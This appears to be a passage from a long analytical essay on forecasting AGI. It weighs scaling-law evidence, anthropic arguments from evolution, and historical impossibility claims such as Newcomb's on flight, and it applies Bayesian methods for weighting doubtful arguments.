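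The two rules give very different answers for evolution. Under SSA, if the relevant group is intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of whether this was easy or hard, because all intelligent beings will find that they evolved. Under SIA, easy evolution is favoured by a factor of about $10^{1000}$ because it produces that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom write that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution, even if the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. They acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. A doubter can avoid the conclusion by rejecting SIA, so evidence that also counts under SSA is more useful.

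Abilities that evolved more than once are one such kind of evidence. The selection effect guarantees that every step towards human intelligence happened among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also good at solving problems. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

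This makes it unlikely that getting from the simplest nervous systems to learning and tool use took extraordinary luck. Evolving the first nervous systems may still have taken such luck, because all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. So may reaching human-level intelligence, because none of them did. An octopus brain might also work in a way that can't be extended much further. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else.

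The timing of evolution is also informative. Suppose that intelligence requires $n$ steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time $t$ is then proportional to $t^n$. If $T$ is the whole habitable period, the share of successful planets that finish by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

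Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for 5.6 billion years in total. If evolving intelligence required seven hard steps, about one in five of the planets where it evolved would have finished this early. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 steps less than one in a billion, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. But Earth's timing doesn't limit how hard each step is, and would be consistent with a single step that had odds of one in $10^{1000}$.

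Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the second step and that SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. This is a reason to think artificial general intelligence is feasible, especially if the hard part of designing it corresponds to what evolved after nervous systems appeared. It doesn't show which method would work or what resources it would take.

### From lower error to general intelligence

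The scaling argument does concern a particular method. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both now at Anthropic, reported that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. The measure is pretraining loss, the average surprisal of the tokens in text that the model hasn't seen. A common form of the relationship is a power law with a floor:

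$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the amount of computation, and $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never completely predictable. Researchers estimate $a$ and $\alpha$ from experiments. The 2020 team used a version of the formula without $L_\infty$ and found an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much computation removes 11% of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes about a million times as much computation.

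People who doubt that language models can reach AGI can check this relationship and accept it. To conclude that ability will keep rising until the models can do all human cognitive work, optimists need two more premises: that lower error brings the necessary abilities, and that the past trend will continue.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) contains the best public data on both. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on a private collection of its own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning, had about 0.91, and the model that started producing major mathematical proofs had about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

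Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This is a reasonable extrapolation, since something new has appeared at each level so far. But the scaling argument depends on the stronger claim that everything a human job requires will eventually appear, which can't be shown from the curve.

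Ability can also change when loss doesn't. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
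| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored lower than both o1 and o3. A low loss can still be useful, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o and didn't receive the same training in reasoning as o1 and o3. But nobody could have predicted these scores from the power law.

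Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also doubts that the lower loss in 2026 necessarily caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

### Extending the curve

The second premise, that the trend will continue, did not hold in 2026, because loss fell faster than the trend predicted rather than more slowly, as sceptics had expected. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the power law implies that loss falls by a smaller amount each year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old line in January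 2026 would have given six and a half years for loss to fall from 0.904 to 0.76, but at the new rate it takes eleven months.

Extrapolating the new line isn't reliable either. The loss would reach 0.70 in about five months and zero in about five years, but a loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty. The line must flatten at some point, and OpenAI doesn't know the lowest achievable loss.

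How soon it will bend depends partly on why the fall sped up. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term investments in research and computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the research. In a LessWrong forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the fall was OpenAI catching up. The average fall since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, might then be a better guide to the future pace, and at that rate reaching 0.70 would take about a year. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

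OpenAI expects that loss will fall more slowly as it nears its floor, though smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence. This may be true, but an optimist could then count either a fast or a slow fall in loss as good news. To test the claim, one would have to say in advance which ability should appear at which loss, and what its absence would mean.

### Is it still scaling?

The power law assumes that only the amount of computation changes, but in practice developers also keep changing the method. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI models' capabilities, although computing power may still be the most important resource for research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that outsiders have generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic uses.

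METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the same conclusion. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a news report on the assessment, says that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this, and estimated that AI's contribution to research might explain 80% of the acceleration. That figure is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

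Even the trend in benchmark scores includes a change of method, the introduction of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that on three of four measures, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. On those three, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

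"Scaling" can mean training the same kind of model with more computation, which explains only part of the recent progress. It can also mean whatever AI companies do to improve their models, but then "scaling will reach AGI" means little more than that AI research will succeed. An optimist who cites the reliable curve for scaling in the narrow sense, then credits scaling in the broad sense with every later success, is no longer arguing about the same approach.

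Sceptics can do the same in reverse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling alone will not be enough and that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he says that recent gains on METR's tasks probably came largely from tools such as code interpreters, and he counts this as a vindication of his view. He is right that these gains don't show that larger models alone would have been enough. But if sceptics count every successful addition as a win, they may keep claiming that language models can't reach AGI even if systems built around them do.

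Before extending a trend, one should write down which changes would still count as the same approach. For example, someone might allow reinforcement learning and tools but not a new kind of network. If a new kind of network then produces AGI, the forecast about the original approach was wrong, even if AGI arrives by the predicted date.

### Would a new paradigm take long?

Many people infer that if language models can't become AGI, it must be a long way off. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post from May 2026 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this doesn't follow. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. If a period has lasted $T$ years, the rule gives the chance that it lasts more than another $t$ years as

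$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years. Alexander expects such advances to come even sooner, because the number of researchers is growing and AI is starting to help them. Companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly.

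This is a good answer to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as proof of a long delay. But the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as important as the transformer, and the same chance of waiting more than 48 years for something as important as deep learning. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the formula in 1970 would have expected the next landmark by about 1973.

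The best reply is that the rule estimates the wait for any major advance, not the particular one AGI requires. Transformers, chatbots and written reasoning were all major advances, but someone who thinks something is still missing will say none of them supplied it. If AGI needs two more advances on the scale of the transformer, and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years of the previous one, the chance that both do is about 6%.

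Alexander also predicts that if scaling stops working, companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have until one works, and progress will then continue at the old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals is good enough, which anyone who expects a long delay doubts. His only evidence for it is that earlier paradigms allowed scaling to continue. His narrower conclusion, that there is a substantial chance of AGI within several years even if it needs a new paradigm, doesn't depend on this prediction.

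### The claim that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

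Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any humans achieve it. They said language models had reached the first two. The proofs that models have produced since then are good evidence of the third too, at least in mathematics.

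Critics object that the models lack things such as bodies, goals of their own and the ability to learn from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require these things. They note that Stephen Hawking was intelligent though he could hardly move, and that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game can play as well as one who took a single year. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

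These examples give their definition some independent support, because a sceptic will also agree that Hawking was intelligent. But each example removes only one ability. Hawking had goals and learned from experience, as does a slow chess student. It doesn't follow that a system can lack all these abilities at once and still be generally intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story objects that the definition shifts. It starts with the tasks humans can do, but when a critic mentions tasks that need a body, the reply is that including them would be biased towards humans.

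The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough look-up table, like Blockhead's, could give the right answers without any intelligence, so it matters how a system produces its answers. This is a fair point about evidence, but Maudlin also claims that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the visible universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which the commentary disputes.

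Chen says that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. This standard is what one person can do, and no one can do every kind of cognitive work. A model could therefore meet it without meeting a definition that requires the full range of human work. Someone who accepts Chen's argument and someone who forecasts AGI for 2030 may agree completely about what today's models can do.

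## How far an impossibility argument should change a probability

An argument with a doubtful premise may still deserve some weight in deciding how much to believe its conclusion, because the premise may be true. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a method for setting this weight for calculations about very unlikely disasters, and the same method works for claims about AI.

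### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening has shown this only on the condition that the calculation is right. A proof that some approach can't reach AGI comes with the same condition. Let $S$ mean that the approach succeeds, and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound, so that its premises are true and its conclusion follows. Then

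$$P(S) = P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

If the argument is a proof of impossibility, $P(S \mid A)$ is zero and only the second term is left. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in the proof and would give the approach a 30% chance if the proof failed. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

| Confidence in the argument | "Impossible", 10% chance if the argument fails | "Impossible", 30% chance if it fails | "Impossible", 60% chance if it fails | "Certain to succeed", 30% chance if it fails |
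|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 65% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 93% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99.3% |

Raising confidence in the impossibility argument from 90% to 99% makes the approach ten times less likely to succeed, while doubling its chance of success if the argument is wrong only doubles the overall probability. Hardly anyone can tell whether they are 90% or 99% sure of an argument, so the 3% is a rough figure.

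The last column applies the formula to an argument that success is certain. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones. The scaling argument, for example, assumes that lower prediction error brings every necessary ability and that the trend continues. Someone who gives each premise an independent 80% chance should be 64% confident in the argument. If success still has a 30% chance when the argument fails, the overall probability of success is about 75%, which is high but well short of certainty.

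People who refute an impossibility proof sometimes talk as if they had shown that the approach works, which would mean replacing the 30% with 100%.

If an impossibility argument is sound, the approach fails, so the probability that the argument is sound can't be higher than the probability that the approach fails. Someone who gives an approach a 70% chance of working can therefore be at most 30% confident in any proof that it is impossible. If they read a proof and feel 90% sure of it, their estimates are inconsistent. They can either lower the 70% or decide they trust one of the premises less than they thought, and which is reasonable depends on the evidence for the premises.

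Ord and colleagues give evidence of how often careful arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, though most were small. Ord and colleagues also describe a safety analysis for a particle accelerator on Long Island, which put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times that risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the analysis, an observation selection effect like the one that complicates the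 argument from evolution. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the original conclusion was true despite the flaw.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating $P(A)$ by asking separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built from it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. In the impossibility arguments about AI, the calculations are usually correct. LeCun's algebra is correct, and so is the reduction in the Ingenia theorem if it concerns arbitrary data. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the model fits the systems that people want to judge.

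### How much a circular argument adds

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have used the same kind of probability to explain what is wrong with circular arguments. In their Bayesian account, the strength of an argument depends on how much it should change someone's confidence in the conclusion. If $C$ is the conclusion and $E$ is the evidence that the speaker offers, Bayes' rule gives

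$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

If the speaker believes a premise only because they already believe the conclusion, the premise adds no evidence. The last fraction is then 1, and the hearer should be as confident as before.

Some arguments that look circular are supported by evidence. Physicists might cite certain tracks in a cloud chamber as evidence that electrons exist, and also describe those tracks as signs of electrons. That description assumes electrons exist. But a doubter can see the tracks and agree that they are more likely to appear if electrons exist. If the doubter starts at 50% and thinks the tracks are four times as likely with electrons as without, their confidence should rise to 80%.

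The more independent support a premise has, the more it should change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that language models will never solve long puzzles by themselves, and then learns that models from 2025 fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. This failure was certain if the claim is true, but it was also quite likely, say 80%, if the claim is false, because early models fail at many things that later ones can do. The probability of the claim therefore rises only to about 56%. Inferring from the failure that the limit is permanent, and then counting that permanence as further evidence, would use the same observation twice.

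### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

People who distrust impossibility arguments like to cite the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. His argument was better than its reputation. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article from September 1901, began with a law of geometry. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold, like its volume, but the surface of its wings grows only fourfold. For a machine of length $L$,

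$$\frac{\text{wing surface}}{\text{weight}} \propto \frac{L^2}{L^3} = \frac{1}{L}$$

so larger machines are always at a disadvantage. He saw the same law in animals, since most fliers are insects and the condor is said to struggle into the air after a big meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. To carry a man, inventors would need a new metal or a new force.

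Newcomb returned to the subject in October 1903, in an article he later reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He imagined a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch case and able to carry a button around the room. Suppose it weighs 1 gram and its wings can hold up 4 grams. If every dimension is doubled, it weighs 8 grams and can hold up 16. If every dimension is doubled again, it weighs 64 grams and can hold up 64, so it can no longer carry the button.

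Alexander Graham Bell had already objected that an inventor doesn't have to keep the same design and could, in effect, join many small machines together. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines built on the same model. He then asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand small machines, but didn't pursue the question. Yet by the end of the chapter he claimed that the case against long-distance flight with known materials and forces was as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact can be.

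On 8 December 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed when it was launched by catapult over the Potomac (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Aerodrome Fraud*, 2013). Carter and Carter (2005), in *The Langley‐Newcomb brouhaha over the flying machine*, write that the astronomer Simon Newcomb had opposed the project as a waste of government money because the necessary technology did not exist yet. Nine days after Langley's failure, the Wright brothers flew. In October 1908, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported that Newcomb still didn't share the public's belief in great progress. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him.

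The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed. A machine of twice the size can therefore hold itself up by flying about 41% faster, since 4 × 1.41² is about 8. Newcomb acknowledged in the same chapter that a tilted plate can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. The extra speed takes more power, so there is still a largest possible machine, but Newcomb never calculated its size. He asked whether any machine could be big enough for a human being and said only that one might well hesitate to answer yes. The aeronautical engineer Ilan Kroo, in an article in Smithsonian Magazine, finds that the law doesn't limit aeroplanes until they are much bigger than the Airbus A380, which can weigh 550 tonnes at take-off.

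Newcomb also asked too much of the materials, calling for a sheet of metal twenty metres on each side, a millimetre thick and as stiff as a board. The Wrights' wings had about an eighth of that area, and wooden frames and wires made them stiff. His other worry was that a pilot who slowed down would fall "a dead mass", and that any engine failure would be fatal. But during the 1890s Otto Lilienthal made some two thousand flights in gliders, without an engine, and landed safely from nearly all of them before a crash killed him.

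A reader in 1903 could have judged the argument's theory, model and arithmetic separately, as Ord and colleagues recommend. The theory and the arithmetic each deserved perhaps 99% confidence. The model assumed that a large machine must be a scaled-up copy of a small one, and after Bell's objection it deserved much less, say 30%. Multiplying these gives about a 29% chance that the argument was sound, which leaves a 71% chance that it failed. If the reader thought practical flight within ten years had a 30% chance should the argument fail, the overall chance would be about 21%. The 30% for the model is easier to choose in hindsight, but Newcomb had seen Bell's objection.

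Newcomb wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference about something people have long sought and never found. Optimists about AI should take this point seriously.

### Impossibility claims that have held up

His example was the trisection of an angle, and there he was right. No one will ever find a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with compass and straightedge. Wantzel proved this in the same 1837 paper as his result about doubling the cube. To trisect an angle of 60°, one would have to construct the length $x = \cos 20°$, which satisfies

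$$8x^3 - 6x - 1 = 0$$

This equation has no solution that is a fraction, so it can't be reduced to a simpler one. Compass and straightedge can solve only equations that reduce to a chain of square roots, and an irreducible cubic never does.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the conservation of energy as a prediction that no perpetual motion machine will work. The law has support from every branch of physics and chemistry, most of it from people with no interest in perpetual motion, so an inventor who doubts the prediction has independent reasons to accept the law.

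In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to the trisection of the angle, the doubling of the cube or the squaring of the circle. It was right that all four were impossible, but its evidence was a long record of failed attempts. It had none of the modern proofs, and physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s.

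Newcomb also relied on a record of failure, and he was wrong. One difference is that the compass and straightedge had not changed between Euclid's day and 1775, so two thousand years of failures all involved the same tools. Inventors of flying machines had only recently got light petrol engines, and earlier failures with muscle and steam were weak evidence about what those engines could do. A record of failed attempts at AGI is closer to the record on flight, because the methods and computers keep changing.

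*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty impossibility results and marks most of them as proved, some only under strict assumptions. The results include theorems on what a program can verify about other programs and on how many kinds of fairness a decision can satisfy at once. But the survey assumes that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, so its results limit what people can guarantee about an AI system and don't bear on whether anyone can build one.

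### Why lists of famous mistakes mislead

Newcomb appears on many lists of experts who declared something impossible and were soon proved wrong. Armstrong and colleagues open their discussion of predictions with another common example, a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that carried ten passengers. Readers may conclude that claims of impossibility are usually wrong.

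Lists of famous impossibility claims can't show how often experts are wrong, because false claims are more likely to become famous. It makes news when someone builds a machine that experts called impossible, but people rarely write about the engineers who correctly told an inventor that a machine wouldn't work. Suppose experts make 1,000 impossibility claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. If half of the false claims and 1% of the true ones become famous, a list of famous claims will contain 50 false ones and 9 true ones. Experts will appear to be wrong about 85% of the time, when they are wrong 10% of the time.

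Sceptics about AI have their own list of forecasts, such as Herbert Simon's from 1965, and it has the same fault. So does any set of arguments chosen for their instructive mistakes, including those of von Neumann, Bar-Hillel and van Rooij. To estimate how often such arguments fail, one would have to collect all the impossibility claims of a given kind from a given period before checking how they turned out.

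### The 2014 study of AI predictions

Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, which two researchers had gathered by searching the literature online. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the dates showed no sign of converging. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

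The study separates these timelines from three other types of prediction. Scenarios are predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold, and plans are predictions that a particular method will work if someone carries it out. The third type, "issues and metastatements", covers problems with an approach, including claims that it is impossible. Forecasters may base any of these on models, trends, comparisons with similar cases, philosophical arguments or plain judgement. The psychological research the study draws on suggests that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, which AGI forecasters rarely get. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trust a model that others can examine part by part more than its author's opinion.

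The case of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows how hard it is to judge an impossibility argument when it first appears. In 1965 he published *Alchemy and AI*, which contradicted experts in AI, a field in which he had no background. But he was right that the optimism of the time would fade, and he gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious processes people use to recognise things. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient".

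But Dreyfus also wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought people would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. Digital computers later became better at chess than any human. Dreyfus had found real obstacles for the programs of 1965, but his evidence covered only those programs. Armstrong and colleagues say that readers at the time had good grounds to reject his paper but would have been wrong to do so. They advise being less certain. Under the formula, an AI researcher in 1965 who gave Dreyfus's argument a 30% chance of being sound would have planned differently from one who gave it no chance.

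Forecasters also cannot be relied on to judge their own predictions. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions about 2009. When nine volunteers checked them, 42% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive. A review that Kurzweil commissioned himself found 102 out of 108 correct.

The study also warns that it is much harder to predict when a breakthrough will happen if it needs a new idea than if it needs only hard work. Its example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved at the time.

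### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled experts for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It asked how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to produce AGI. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers to language models, but the question was only about scaling up current approaches, including those that aren't language models. Someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a language model with a better training method to achieve AGI.

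The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them from universities and 19% from companies. They chose which topics to answer: 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about as many answered the question on AGI, the 76% would be about 110 to 130 people. AAAI warns in the chapter on embodied AI that people who choose a topic may not be typical.

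The 76% is the share of respondents who were sceptical, not the probability that they are right. It should change a probability according to how much more likely such a result would be if scaling can't reach AGI than if it can. Suppose the chance of such a large sceptical majority was 80% in the first case and 50% in the second, given how badly experts have predicted when AI advances would arrive. Someone who began at even odds should then put the probability that scaling can't reach AGI at about 62%. The respondents had also read many of the same papers and seen the same models fail, so their 475 answers are far from independent. They answered by early 2025, before most of the growth in METR's time horizons, but that growth doesn't prove them wrong because the question was only about scale.

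### Adding weak arguments together

Several doubtful arguments can together make a strong case. Suppose four arguments each claim to show that an approach is impossible, and each has a 40% chance of being sound. One alone would reduce a 30% chance of success to 18%. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are unsound is 0.6⁴, or 13%, and the chance of success falls to about 4%. A single proof with 90% confidence would reduce it to 3%.

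The result is different if the arguments share a premise. They might all assume that future systems will learn in the same way as present ones. If that premise has a 50% chance of being true, and each argument has an 80% chance of being sound when it is true, then each argument still has a 40% chance of being sound overall. But all four fail if the premise is false, so the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 50%. The chance of success therefore stays at 15%, only slightly lower than it would be with the first argument alone.

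Ord and colleagues describe a better combination of arguments in the case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists first argued that any black holes the machine made would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they argued that a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. In case that was wrong too, they used the observed ages of white dwarfs and neutron stars. Black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long ago. This last argument depends mainly on astronomical observations, so it can hold even if physicists are wrong about how black holes evaporate.

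In 2026 Solomon Shalom Lijo proposed a combined case against AGI. He accepts that the Ingenia theorem proves too much, and puts four obstacles in its place:

1. the energy and computation required;
2. the long development and shared culture that people learn from;
3. the ability to apply knowledge of causes to new situations, which he connects with having a body;
4. the lack of any general specification of what it would mean to exceed human intelligence.

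He says that none of these is decisive alone, but that together they rule out any plausible path from current methods to a system that exceeds human intelligence in under ten years. He doesn't claim that such a system is impossible in principle.

An approach has to clear all of these hurdles, so each one lowers its chance of success. With a 70% chance at each of four independent hurdles, an approach has a 24% chance of clearing them all. Lijo argues that the hurdles aren't independent, because any fix for one makes another worse. If clearing the first cut the chance at each of the others to 50%, the total would drop to 9%. But if clearing the first raised the others to 90%, the total would be 51%. His case therefore depends more on whether clearing one hurdle makes the others harder or easier than on how many hurdles there are.

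Training a system on millions of simulated situations may, as he says, help it cope with new ones but require more computation. By contrast, a method that learned from far fewer examples would save data and computation and bring machines closer to the way children learn. The fourth hurdle matters only if the goal is to exceed people, because a system that did the full range of human cognitive work would be an AGI without clearing it.

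Some of Lijo's evidence, including Apple's puzzle study and the launch of ARC-AGI-3, also has a common weakness because it shows failures of particular models. Treating those failures as lasting obstacles assumes that later models will fail in the same way, but later models soon did far better on ARC-AGI-3. To his credit, Lijo names three results that would refute him, including a threshold for learning from few examples and another for handling new tasks without retraining.

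Optimists have to make the same allowance when they add up evidence. Rising benchmark scores, longer time horizons and new mathematical proofs come from the same few families of models, and mostly from tasks where a computer can check the answer, so they amount to fewer than three independent reasons to expect AGI soon. If progress on such tasks doesn't carry over to work that a computer can't check, all three become much weaker evidence.
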